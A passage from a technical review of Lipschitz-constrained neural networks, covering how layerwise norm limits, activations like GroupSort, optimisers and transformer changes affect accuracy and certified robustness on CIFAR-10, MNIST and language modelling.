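Every layer now has norm 1, and the decisions are the same as before. A cap on the spectral norms therefore doesn't remove any decision boundary that the same ReLU network could draw without it. (The repair fails if the matrices must be orthogonal, because dividing a matrix by its norm does not make its singular values equal.)

The logits, however, are now smaller by a factor of the whole product bound, not just the true L. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the product bound of their small network with ordinary training was about 40 times too high. After rescaling, that network would have a product bound of 1 but a steepest observed slope of only about 1/40, so its certificates would be about 40 times smaller than that slope would justify. For a network with AlexNet's product bound of about 790,000, a margin of 10 would shrink to 0.000013. Its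 cross-entropy with τ = 1 would be almost the same as that of a network that outputs zero for every input.

Training under a layerwise limit can find better weights than this rescaling does. The size of the improvement depends on how much slope the layers can keep.

### How ReLU layers lose slope

The absolute value is the simplest function that bends, and a ReLU network computes it as

|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x).

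The first weight matrix is a column with entries 1 and −1, and the second is a row with entries 1 and 1. Each has a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound on the Lipschitz constant is 2, although the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1. Limiting both norms to 1 means dividing each matrix by √2, which reduces the output to |x|/2.

The slope is halved because the column's norm is split between two hidden units, and only one is active at a time. No other choice of weights in a network with one hidden layer does better. Suppose hidden unit i has input weight w_i and output weight v_i, and the output has slope s on the far right and −s on the far left. Only units that switch on or off in between can change the slope, so 2s is at most the sum of |v_i·w_i|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the product of the norms of w and v, which is 1, so s is at most ½.

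Each copy of this construction halves the slope, so stacking ten copies gives a slope of 1/1024, while the product bound is still 1. Each copy also folds the line only once, so a complicated boundary needs many copies.

In the three-point example, a ReLU network of this kind can raise its output by an average of only ½ from the negative point to the two positive ones. Training with cross-entropy therefore behaves as if L were ½, and the τ needed to classify all three points correctly doubles from 2.83 to 5.67. A hinge loss with a required margin of 0.25 finds the right boundary with the function |x|/2 − ¼. The negative point is then 0.5 away from the boundary, but its certificate is only 0.25.

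Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, proved that more layers don't help if the limit applies to the ∞-norm. This norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of a matrix, and it is the appropriate norm when the attacker may change each pixel by up to a fixed amount. Their proof follows the slope of the network's output along a line through the input space. The sizes of all the changes in slope, plus the sizes of the slopes at the two ends, add up to at most twice the product bound. For |x| the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the product bound must be at least 2. For a zigzag with ten bends and slopes of ±1 the total is 22, so the product bound must be at least 11, even though the zigzag has L = 1.

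Huster and colleagues extend the result to the spectral norm on the grounds that it never exceeds the ∞-norm, but it can. A single-column matrix with entries 1 and 1 has an ∞-norm of 1 and a spectral norm of √2.

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) considers networks in which every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, and the activation works on each unit separately, never decreases and has a slope of at most 1. It proves that if the output of such a network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of one factor per layer. No factor can lengthen the gradient, so none can shorten it if the product is to have length 1. ReLU removes the part of the gradient that passes through an inactive unit, so every unit that affects the output has to be active almost everywhere.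 A ReLU that is always active passes its input through unchanged, so the layers combine into a single linear layer.

The theorem rules out an exact |x| but does not establish how close a deep ReLU network can get to it. On handwritten digits, where nothing requires a slope of 1 everywhere, Anil and colleagues found a milder version of the same conflict. They trained a ReLU network with a product bound of 10, and its steepest slope on the training images was about 8. With the tightest limits, about 10% of the units were active on every image, so they acted linearly. In an unconstrained network, hardly any units were active on more than 40% of the images.

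Part of the problem is that the layerwise bound can overestimate L. The |x| network has L = 1, but the layerwise limit forbids it because its two norms are each √2. Huster and colleagues compared the product bound with a joint bound, which treats two layers together and takes the worst combination of active units. For the |x| network, the joint bound is exactly 1. On handwritten digits, networks trained with a penalty on the joint bound reached better certificates, and the output of one of them bent more along a line than the layerwise bound would have allowed.

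### Sorting instead of cutting off

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. In the most common version, the groups are pairs, so the layer outputs the larger and smaller value of each pair. Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the gradient's norm.

With this activation, two layers of norm 1 produce |x| exactly. The first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). Sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), with the larger value first. The second layer multiplies these by 1/√2 and −1/√2 and adds the results:

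|x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

The column and the row both have length 1. Ten stacked copies still have a slope of 1.

To see whether trained networks benefit, the researchers trained them as critics, which maximise the difference between their average outputs on two sets of points. The best critic for the chosen sets is a high-dimensional cone with slope 1 everywhere, which achieves a difference of 1.

| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
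|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Sorting in pairs | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Depth helped only a little with ReLU, and ReLU's scores fell as the number of inputs grew. The task is severe because it penalises any loss of slope, whereas a classifier does not need to maintain its slope everywhere.

Sorting in pairs has a limit of its own. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, prove that a network with this activation and spectral norms of at most 1 cannot exactly compute the following function of one variable:

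N(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ −½, −x for −½ ≤ x ≤ ½, and x − 1 for x ≥ ½.

They also trained small networks to fit N on the interval from −3 to 3, and they think a close approximation is impossible too, though they have no proof. A year earlier, Béthune and colleagues wrote that they knew of no function such networks failed to approximate.

N is the signed distance function of a classifier with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. A network that sorts in pairs can draw these three boundaries, because sorting allows the same rescaling as ReLU, but it can't give every input on the line its full certificate. Prach and Lampert propose an activation shaped like N, with bends that training can move. They prove that a network of width 2 with this activation can compute every piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function of one variable that has finitely many bends, but they have no such proof for functions of more than one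 variable.

ReLU can also keep its slope if the layer around it changes. One design that Prach and Lampert describe, the convex potential layer, subtracts a correction from its own input:

f(x) = x − (2/‖P‖²) · Pᵀ relu(P·x + b).

With a single input, P = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2·relu(x), which equals −|x| and has a slope of ±1 everywhere. The layer is 1-Lipschitz for every P, because the subtraction can only turn a slope of 1 into something between 1 and −1. Adding the constants of the two branches would give a looser bound of 1 + 2 = 3. Such networks are called residual because each layer computes a change to its input rather than a replacement. The subtraction has to be designed with care, since averaging x and |x| also gives a 1-Lipschitz layer, but the result is relu(x), which has slope 0 for negative x.

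### Gradients that shrink on the way back

Limiting a layer's slope also affects how the network learns. Training computes the gradient from the last layer backwards, multiplying it at each layer by the transpose of the weight matrix and by the slopes of the activation. If no layer has a norm above 1, none of these steps can lengthen the gradient, and every singular value below 1 shortens the part of the gradient along its direction.

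This is gradient attenuation. If each of 20 layers keeps 80% of the gradient's length, about 1% of it reaches the first layer. The early layers then learn very slowly with plain gradient descent. Adam's adaptive step sizes can partly make up for the small gradients, but they can't restore the slope that the output has lost.

A cap on the spectral norm allows every singular value to be 1, but Anil and colleagues found that this rarely happens. They compared such a cap with orthonormal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1, for fitting a cone. Both networks had three hidden layers of 512 units, and they tuned Adam's learning rate separately for each. The network with orthonormal matrices learned in fewer steps and fitted the cone better, and its advantage grew with the number of inputs.

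Another experiment separates the effect of the matrices from that of the activation. The researchers trained 1-Lipschitz networks to estimate the Wasserstein-1 distance between real handwritten digits and digits from an image generator. A network that loses slope underestimates this distance, so higher estimates are better. With ReLU and capped matrices, the estimate was 0.95. Replacing the capped matrices with orthonormal ones raised it to 1.40, replacing ReLU with sorting in pairs raised it to 1.36, and making both changes raised it to 2.16. The estimate with ReLU and capped matrices was therefore less than half the best one, even though the networks had only three layers.

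Anil and colleagues also prove a result about networks with capped spectral norms that compute a function whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. Orthonormal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1, can replace all the weight matrices in such a network without changing the function. Most useful classifiers don't satisfy the gradient condition exactly, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

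### What the approximation theorems cover

A network with unlimited layers can approximate any continuous function, but the standard proofs use large weights. Prach and Lampert cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output as closely as desired. Individual layers in those networks may still have norms above 1.

Anil and colleagues proved the first such result for networks with a limit on every layer. Their networks have a single output and an activation that sorts values in pairs. For perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm, each row of the first weight matrix must have length at most 1, and every later matrix must have an ∞-norm of at most 1. If they are large enough, these networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set of inputs as closely as desired.

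The proof relies on the fact that the maximum and minimum of two permitted networks are also permitted networks. One can build the maximum by placing the two networks side by side, sorting their outputs and taking the larger one. This stacks their first matrices on top of each other, which leaves the length of the longest row unchanged but can raise the spectral norm by a factor of up to √2. The proof therefore fails for spectral norm limits, the case most relevant in practice, and Anil and colleagues leave that case open. Béthune and colleagues state their theory for networks that satisfy the theorem's limits but run their experiments with orthogonal matrices, and acknowledge that no universality proof exists for these.

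If examples of opposite class are always more than some distance ε apart, the signed distance function can have an absolute value of at least ε/2 at every example. The theorem implies that some constrained network approximates this function more closely than ε/2, and that network classifies every example correctly. Béthune and colleagues conclude that networks with limits of this type can reach 100% accuracy on any separable classes. The theorem doesn't bound the size of the network needed or show that training would find it.

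*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) constructs residual networks that compute one 1-Lipschitz function after another. For inputs with d entries, one of its constructions uses d + 3 channels. An unchanged copy of the input occupies d of them, and another stores the first function's value while the network computes the second. The network can therefore compute each new function from the original input instead of a version distorted by earlier layers.

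Less is proven for networks with vector outputs, such as a classifier with ten classes. Anil and colleagues extend their theorem to vectors only when the ∞-norm measures both the input and the output. For ℓ2 perturbations, one can apply the theorem to each logit separately. A perturbation of length r can then change the lead of one logit over another by up to 2r, so the certified radius is M/2, where M is the margin. If the whole logit vector were 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, the radius would be M/√2, about 41% larger. Béthune and colleagues prove that 1-Lipschitz vector functions can produce any boundary between several classes. It is unproven whether networks with spectral norm limits and sorting can approximate all such functions. Prach and Lampert show that these networks cannot compute every 1-Lipschitz function exactly, even with one input and one output.

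### How far apart image classes are

These guarantees matter in practice only if images of different classes are far enough apart. Béthune and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues that the classes of most image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, are separable. Huster and colleagues measured that, for 95% of the images, the nearest image of another class was at least 4.06 away in MNIST and 4.58 away in CIFAR-10, in the ℓ2 norm with pixel values from 0 to 1. Half of the CIFAR-10 distance is 2.29, more than four times the attack budget of 0.5 that reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero.

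The distances also show how little the limit L = 1 restricts the classification of these training images. In CIFAR-10, 95% of the images are at least 4.58 from every other class. We can give each of these images a logit of 4.58/√2, or 3.24, for its own class and zero for the other nine. The logit vectors of two classes are then exactly 4.58 apart, so the assignment satisfies L = 1. By Kirszbraun's theorem, it extends to a 1-Lipschitz function on all possible images. This function classifies all the selected images correctly, with a probability of 74% for the right class and a cross-entropy loss of 0.30 at τ = 1.

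Real networks fall well short of it. Chiron and colleagues' network with L = 1, for example, has an average confidence of about 40%. That figure comes from test images, which are harder than training images, but poor generalisation is probably not the main reason for the gap. Huster and colleagues observed that certificates under such constraints tend to be similar on training and validation data, and that more capacity or longer training hardly improves them. Prach and Lampert also consider fitting the training data the bigger challenge for 1-Lipschitz networks. So L = 1 alone does not force the training loss on CIFAR-10 to be as high as it is in such networks. Much of the excess probably comes from the layers and the difficulty of training them, although a network may also need far more parameters to compute such a smooth fit.

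The position of Béthune and colleagues explains why some errors disappear when training uses a larger τ or a more suitable required margin, since the network could already draw the right boundary. Lost slope explains why a nominal limit of 1 can act like a much lower one, so that the same network needs a larger τ to fit its data. It also explains why a trained network can have a smaller certified radius, which rescaling the logits cannot restore. Neither argument guarantees accuracy on new images. The function that fits the CIFAR-10 training images only has to memorise them, and Huster and colleagues expect their own similar construction to generalise poorly.

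## How much accuracy and robustness does each degree of tightness give?

Chiron and colleagues measured the effect of tightness by training the same network on CIFAR-10 under eight limits, from L = 1 to L = 128. The network was a ResNet-18 with orthogonal layers and an activation that sorts values in pairs. They trained it three times at each limit, attacked it with AutoAttack at the usual budget of ε = 0.5, and calculated its certified accuracy at the usual radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

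The table gives their averages for five of the limits and for two networks without a limit. The last column is the average confidence minus the accuracy, in percentage points.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack (ε = 0.5) | Certified accuracy (ε = 0.14) | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% | −23.0 |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% | −13.5 |
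| L = 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% | −3.2 |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% | +1.5 |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% | +5.5 |
| No limit, ordinary training | 93.0% | 0.3% | none | +4.7 |
| No limit, adversarial training | 87.0% | 61.9% | none | +7.6 |

Clean accuracy rises with every increase in L, but both measures of robustness peak at L = 4. The tightest limit is therefore a poor choice even for someone who cares only about robustness. It scores 15 points lower than L = 4 on clean accuracy, 4 points lower on accuracy under attack and 6 points lower on certified accuracy. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard deviation between runs was below half a point for every figure.

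The two robustness columns use different maximum sizes for the input change, so they can't be compared with each other. At L = 1, certified accuracy is higher than accuracy under attack only because the certificate covers changes less than a third as large as those allowed in the attack.

### Why L = 4 beats L = 1

Certified accuracy is the clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct predictions whose certificate is large enough. Loosening the limit raises clean accuracy but lowers that share. A certified radius of 0.14 requires a margin of √2·L·0.14, or about 0.2·L.

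| L | Correct predictions that survive the attack | Correct predictions with a certificate | Margin needed for the certificate | Gradient weight at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 89% | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 66% | 79% | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 54% | 55% | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 48% | 36% | 6.4 | 0.002 |
| 128 | 37% | 1% | 25.6 | 0.000000000008 |

The last column is the cross-entropy weight 1/(1 + exp(m)), assuming only one rival class matters. At L = 1, an image reaches the required margin almost as soon as the network classifies it correctly, while the loss still has a strong gradient toward a larger margin. At L = 128, the required margin is 25.6, and the gradient practically vanishes long before the margin gets that large. Most correct predictions at L = 128 are therefore never certified, although many of them survive a real attack with a larger budget.

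Going from L = 1 to L = 4 multiplies clean accuracy by 1.24 and the certified share by 0.90, so certified accuracy rises. Going from L = 4 to L = 16 multiplies them by 1.09 and 0.69, so certified accuracy falls. Because the five limits are far apart, the real peak could be anywhere between 1 and 16. The peak also depends on the budget. With a budget of zero, robust accuracy is the same as clean accuracy, so the loosest limit gives the highest robust accuracy.

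Dividing the L = 4 network's logits by 4 would give a network that satisfies the limit L = 1 with the same accuracy and certificates, so the limit itself allows the better result. Training at L = 1 produced a worse function, most likely because the better one has a higher cross-entropy at that scale, as in the three-point example.

### Confidence under a tight limit

The most robust network in the sweep, at L = 4, is clearly under-confident. Its accuracy is 78.2%, but its average confidence is only about 65%, which implies an average test loss of at least 0.43. The limit is probably still keeping the loss high where robustness is highest, so some tightness is useful. The gap between confidence and accuracy changes sign somewhere between L = 16 and L = 32, and Chiron and colleagues use this gap to adjust L automatically during training. They found the same shift from under-confidence to over-confidence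 on CIFAR-100.

Low confidence does not explain these networks' robustness. Chiron and colleagues also trained an unconstrained ResNet-18 with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. Its confidence was 4.8 points below its accuracy, a larger gap than at L = 16, but AutoAttack still reduced its accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 46.1% for the constrained network.

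### Compared with ordinary and adversarial training

Even the loosest limit in the sweep, L = 128, raises accuracy under attack from 0.3% with ordinary training to 32.8%, while lowering clean accuracy by 4.4 points. Almost none of this gain is certified, since certified accuracy at this limit is below 1%.

Adversarial training beats L = 4, the most robust constrained network in the table, on both measures that apply to it, by about 9 points on clean images and 10 points under attack. Its clean accuracy is almost the same as at L = 32, but its accuracy under attack is 61.9% instead of 41.9%. A variant that trains on inputs altered to distort the network's confidence reached 88.8% on clean images and 58.1% under attack, which matches the clean accuracy at L = 128 and is 25 points more robust.

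The reason to choose a constrained network is its guaranteed accuracy under attack. If the bound on L is correct, no attack can push the L = 4 network below 62.1% at a radius of 0.14, whereas a stronger attack could lower the adversarially trained network's 61.9%. On these figures, someone who needs only good results against known attacks has little reason to prefer a norm constraint.

### What the sweep can and cannot show

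Chiron and colleagues impose L by multiplying every orthogonal layer by L^(1/18), because the longest path through the network has 18 layers. This factor is 1.08 for L = 4 and 1.31 for L = 128. Increasing each layer's norm by only 8% therefore raised clean accuracy by 15 points.

In a plain stack of such layers without biases, this would be the same as multiplying the logits of a 1-Lipschitz network by L, so the sweep is close to a sweep over the temperature τ. The match is not exact in a ResNet, because many blocks average the output of their layers with an unchanged copy of their input. The factor scales only the layers' output, so a larger L also gives the layers more influence relative to the copy.

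All singular values in a layer are equal at every setting, so the experiment isolates the effect of scale well. But it doesn't test caps that leave some singular values far below the limit, or limits that are looser in some layers than in others. The numbers also come from only one architecture and one set of images.

The comparison with unconstrained networks is less controlled. The unconstrained networks were standard ResNet-18s, trained for 100 passes through the data in ordinary training and 200 in adversarial training. The constrained networks trained for about 2,200 passes and used a normalisation step that centres values without rescaling them. These differences, rather than the limit, may explain some of the 4.4-point gap between L = 128 and ordinary training.

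### Training time

Chiron and colleagues chose 2,200 passes because their automatic method took that long to settle on a value of L. With that much training, the network with L = 1 is unlikely to have stopped at 63.1% because it was trained too briefly. Their choice doesn't prove, however, that a network with a fixed limit needs 22 times as much training as an ordinary one.

With a short training run, time may matter a good deal. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, gave constrained and unconstrained networks the same 50 passes. Their constraint is a penalty and not a hard limit. For every training image x they create a noisy copy y and add

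λ · max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²·‖x − y‖²)

to the loss, where φ(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term is zero as long as the hidden layer's output moves by at most L times the distance between the two images.

With L = 0.032, λ = 10 and an ordinary linear output layer, the penalty barely changed accuracy on MNIST, which was 98.4% with it and 98.2% without it. The penalty lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 76.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.2% to 65.2% on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten easily recognised classes. Khan and colleagues attribute the Imagenette drop to slower convergence, because the constrained network's loss was falling more slowly.

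That explanation is plausible because the penalty doesn't prevent the classification loss from approaching zero. The penalty applies only up to the last hidden layer, so the output layer's weights can grow to compensate, limited only by a very weak weight decay. On MNIST, the classification loss did approach zero at every penalty strength. But Khan and colleagues didn't train the Imagenette networks for longer, so we don't know how much of the gap more training would close.

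They also varied λ from 1 to 100 with the same 50 passes. In this table, stretch is the average distance between the outputs for an image and its noisy copy, divided by the distance between the two inputs.

| Images | Stretch at λ = 1 | Stretch at λ = 100 | Accuracy at λ = 1 | Accuracy at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.049 | 0.021 | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.200 | 0.034 | 78.1% | 67.0% |
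| Imagenette | 0.103 | 0.023 | 76.4% | 30.7% |

The final stretch is similar on all three sets, but the loss of accuracy ranges from 0.4 to 46 points. A setting that barely affects accuracy on handwritten digits can greatly reduce it on photographs. Imagenette also has by far the fewest training images (9,469), so 50 passes give it far fewer training steps than the other sets.

### How the optimiser changes the exchange rate

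How much a given bound hurts performance also depends on how training enforces it. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained about 1,600 small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, limits and learning rates. For each range of bounds, they kept the network with the lowest validation loss. Networks trained with Muon, a recent optimiser, consistently reached lower losses at lower bounds than networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

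Muon changes the update for each weight matrix so that its singular values are all roughly equal. The spectral norm of the update is then at most the learning rate η, whatever the gradient looks like. This turns ordinary weight decay into a hard limit. If decay with strength λ multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step and the update adds at most η to their norm w, growth stops at the latest when

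w = w·(1 − λη) + η,

which gives w = 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, for example, a matrix that starts below a norm of 10 never exceeds it. AdamW's updates have no such maximum norm, so the same argument doesn't work there.

Weight decay shrinks all singular values by the same proportion, including small ones that do no harm. Newhouse and colleagues therefore designed a "soft cap" that acts mainly on the large ones. It replaces the weight matrix W with W − α·W·Wᵀ·W, then replaces this new W with W + α·W·Wᵀ·W. This applies x − αx³ and then x + αx³ to each singular value x, using only matrix multiplications to compute the products. The method sets α just large enough to undo the largest possible growth in one step. If the limit is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, a singular value could grow to 1.1, and α ≈ 0.16 brings it back to 1. With the same α, a singular value of 0.5 falls only to 0.498.

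On CIFAR-10, the soft cap, a more exact "hard cap" and spectral normalisation, which scales down the whole matrix, all had lower bounds than Muon with plain weight decay and came within one percentage point of its accuracy.

Newhouse and colleagues also compared two networks with a clean accuracy of about 45%. The one trained using Muon with the soft cap had a bound of 15.2, and the one trained using AdamW with weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. When they attacked both on 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the perturbations grew. It gave the correct class a lower probability on clean images, but this probability fell more slowly.

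Their bounds are on a different scale from those of Chiron and colleagues because these researchers measure a vector by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries, which is its ℓ2 length divided by the square root of the number of entries. For a network with 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, dividing their bound by √(3072/10), or about 17.5, gives the ℓ2 bound. The two networks therefore have ℓ2 bounds of about 0.87 and 435.

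The factor of 500 between them means little by itself, because rescaling the logits could remove it. The attack results are the evidence that the first network is more robust, but they come from a single pair of networks that differ in optimiser as well as constraint. Both networks are also much less accurate than a ResNet.

### Why standard attention has no bound

Transformers need more than a limit on the weights. An attention layer processes a sequence of tokens, such as words or parts of words, each represented by a vector. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The output for a token is an average of all the values, weighted according to the products of that token's query with every key.

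A small example shows how these products make the slope unlimited. Let there be three tokens, each a single number, at 0, a and −a, and let all the weight matrices equal 1. The middle token has a product of zero with every key, so it gives each value the same weight and its output is 0. Now move it to a small number δ. Its products with the outer tokens become δ·a and −δ·a, so the average shifts towards a. For small δ the output is approximately

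δ·(1 + 2a²)/3.

The slope is 1 at a = 1, about 67 at a = 10 and about 6,667 at a = 100. No finite L bounds the slope for every a, even though every weight matrix has a norm of exactly 1.

The slope is bounded if the tokens can't become arbitrarily large. Ordinary transformers limit token size with layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard size. But Brau and colleagues point out that layer normalisation has no finite Lipschitz constant either, because its gain grows without limit as the entries of a token become equal.

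Newhouse and colleagues remove layer normalisation and cap the size of the token vectors at the input instead. Inside attention they divide the products by the vector length d, where the standard design divides by √d. They then prove that the Lipschitz constant of the attention step, with respect to its queries, keys and values together, is at most

max(1, ‖v‖·max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ are the largest RMS sizes of any query, key and value. As long as these sizes are at most 1, the bound is 1. Because the same input feeds all three, they also multiply the layer's output by 1/3.

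Newhouse and colleagues also change the shortcuts around each block. A standard transformer adds each block's output to its input, which can double the bound even if the block has a constant of 1. After 24 such additions, the bound could be 2^24, or nearly 17 million. They instead add 23/24 of the input to 1/24 of the block's output, which leaves the bound at 1.

### Language models

On a small task, the transformers did well with a tight bound. Newhouse and colleagues trained models with about 2 million parameters to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. A model with a bound below 2 had 60% accuracy and a validation loss of 1.29. The lowest loss they found, 1.20, came with a bound of about 6. A published reference model with standard attention had a loss of 1.47, although they caution that it may not have been carefully tuned.

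The result was very different for a 145-million-parameter model trained on text from the internet. They started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. They removed layer normalisation and other stabilising parts from the model, made the changes to attention and shortcuts, and limited the norm of every weight matrix. The limits in the table apply to the RMS version of the spectral norm.

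| Limit per matrix | Method | Bound on L | Next-token accuracy | Validation loss | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spectral normalisation | 10 | 21.2% | 5.05 | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | Hard cap | 10^105 | 34.8% | 3.81 | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | Soft cap | 10^110 | 36.5% | 3.57 | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | Spectral normalisation | 10^134 | 36.2% | 3.58 | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | Spectral normalisation | 10^264 | 39.5% | 3.28 | 2.8 billion |
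| None | Original speedrun model | none | 39.4% | 3.28 | 0.7 billion |

With a bound of 10, the model predicts barely half as many tokens correctly as the original. The gap is wider in the probability each model typically gives the correct token, which is 0.6% for the constrained model (a loss of 5.05) and 3.8% for the original (a loss of 3.28). Matching the original required a bound of 10^264 and four times as much training text, so here too the constrained model learned more slowly.

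The bound grows this fast because it compounds from block to block. When every matrix has a norm of 1, no block can enlarge anything. When the limit is 16, the two matrices of a fully connected block can enlarge a change 256-fold, which the block's 1/24 share reduces to a factor of about 11.6. Twelve such blocks account for roughly 10^13. Nearly all the rest comes from attention, where the bound multiplies the largest possible sizes of the queries, keys and values, which have grown through all the earlier layers.

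A Lipschitz bound of 10^264 is too large to give a useful robustness certificate. Even with a margin of 10, the certificate would cover only changes of around 10^-263, while 32-bit arithmetic can't distinguish 1 from 1 + 10^-8. The bound doesn't show that the model is fragile, because the model evidently stays far from the worst case in practice. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the original model.

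Limiting the weights did allow the modified transformer to train stably without layer normalisation, whereas the same model without the limits failed during training. This stability comes from keeping the weights and activations small, which doesn't require a small bound on the whole network.

The bound of 10 is meaningful, but it still gives weak protection against changed words. If the vectors for two words have an RMS size of 1 and are at right angles, they are √2 apart, so the bound allows a swap to move the logits by up to 14 in RMS terms. The logits in this model have an RMS size of at most about 8, so no two outputs can be more than about 16 apart anyway, and the bound excludes almost nothing in this case. It is more informative about small continuous changes to the word vectors, but Newhouse and colleagues attacked only the small image classifiers.

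Even the figure of 10 may be slightly too low. Spectral normalisation relied on two steps of power iteration, and the actual norms exceeded the limit by about 10%. The formula for fully connected blocks also divides by the activation's steepest slope twice, although the rescaled activation already accounts for that slope. Both effects are small at a limit of 1, but a formal certificate would have to correct for them.

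Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz limits in transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

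## Are small weight norms needed for robustness?

In Chiron and colleagues' comparison, the network that best withstood attack got its robustness from adversarial training and had no limit on its weights. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, had already argued that small layer norms may be neither necessary for robustness nor an effective way to get it. Their experiments are old by the field's standards, but their argument still matters. It rests on the difference between a network's steepest slope anywhere and its slope near the data.

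### Global and local slope

The usual argument for norm constraints is that large layer norms give the network a large L, a large L makes the output steep around the images, and a steep output lets a small change to an image alter the prediction. Liang and Huang dispute the first two claims.

The first step fails when layers cancel each other. Suppose one layer multiplies the three entries of its input by 1, 1,000 and 0, and the next multiplies them by 1, 0 and 1,000. Each matrix has a spectral norm of 1,000, so the product bound is a million. But the second layer deletes the entry the first one enlarged, so together they have an L of 1. Liang and Huang's own, more extreme example is a network with arbitrarily large norms whose output is always zero.

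The second step fails because L covers all pairs of inputs, including inputs that look nothing like an image. A local Lipschitz constant only has to satisfy the same inequality for pairs within a given region, such as all points within ε of one image. An attacker with budget ε can't leave that region, so the slope outside it doesn't affect robustness at that image.

For example, take a negative point at −1 and a positive one at +1, and let

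f(x) = relu(20x + 1) − relu(20x − 1) − 1.

This function is −1 up to x = −0.05, rises with slope 20, and is +1 from x = 0.05 onwards. Its L is 20 and its product bound is 40, so the certificate at either point is 0.05 with the true L and 0.025 with the bound, but the decision boundary is at x = 0, a distance of 1 from either point. The function is constant within 0.9 of either point, so its local Lipschitz constant there is zero.

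The function f(x) = x has the same boundary and is therefore equally robust, but its L is 1 and its certificate is 1. The steep function can reach a lower loss, since multiplying it by 10 gives both points a margin of 10 and a loss of 0.00005 while keeping it constant around them. No function with L = 1 can have a loss below 0.313 on these two points. Limiting the local slope does not stop the loss from approaching zero here, because the function can rise entirely in the gap between the classes.

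### Robust networks with an arbitrarily large L

Liang and Huang prove that a perfectly robust network can have any Lipschitz constant, however large. They assume that examples of different classes are more than 2ε apart by some margin, so the regions an attacker can reach from two classes never overlap. They consider this reasonable for any ε too small to change the label a person would give. The activation can be any continuous function, such as ReLU, that is not a straight line and has a continuous, nonzero derivative at one or more points.

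The network outputs a single number, and the predicted class is the nearest whole number. The proof starts from a function that equals the correct class number everywhere within ε of an example. Since the regions of different classes don't touch, this function is continuous on them, so by a standard approximation theorem there is a network that stays within 0.1 of it. That network classifies every example correctly under every permitted perturbation.

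To make L large, the proof adds two regions far from the data. In one, all input values lie between 2 and 3, and in the other they lie between u and 4, where u is slightly above 3. The network must output about −1.1 in the first region and about 0.1 in the second. Its output therefore rises by at least 1 across the gap, and L grows without limit as u approaches 3.

The data in this proof lie between 0 and 1, so the steep part lies outside the range of possible images. The theorem is correct but has little bearing on trained networks. Rescaling gives the same result more simply for a classifier that picks the highest logit, since multiplying all the logits of a robust network by 1,000 increases L by the same factor and changes no prediction.

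Liang and Huang also warn that a small L can reduce accuracy, but their example is a regression problem, not a classification problem. No 1-Lipschitz function fits 1/x well between 0.5 and 1, because the slope there reaches 4 in magnitude.

### Norm regularisation without adversarial training

For their experiments, Liang and Huang trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and compared three ways of keeping the norms down: weight decay, singular value clipping, which caps each singular value, and their own method, norm decay, which adds

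β · (average norm of the layers)

to the loss. The norm is either the ∞-norm, which is based on the rows of the layer's matrix, or the 1-norm, which uses columns instead. Both are much faster to compute for a convolution than the spectral norm.

They attacked the networks with AutoAttack, which could change each pixel value by up to ε = 1/255. This limit is very small, equivalent to an ℓ2 length of at most 0.22, but at 4/255 and 8/255 accuracy was almost zero in every network. The table gives the accuracy under attack without regularisation, with fairly strong regularisation, and with the best of the 20 regularised settings.

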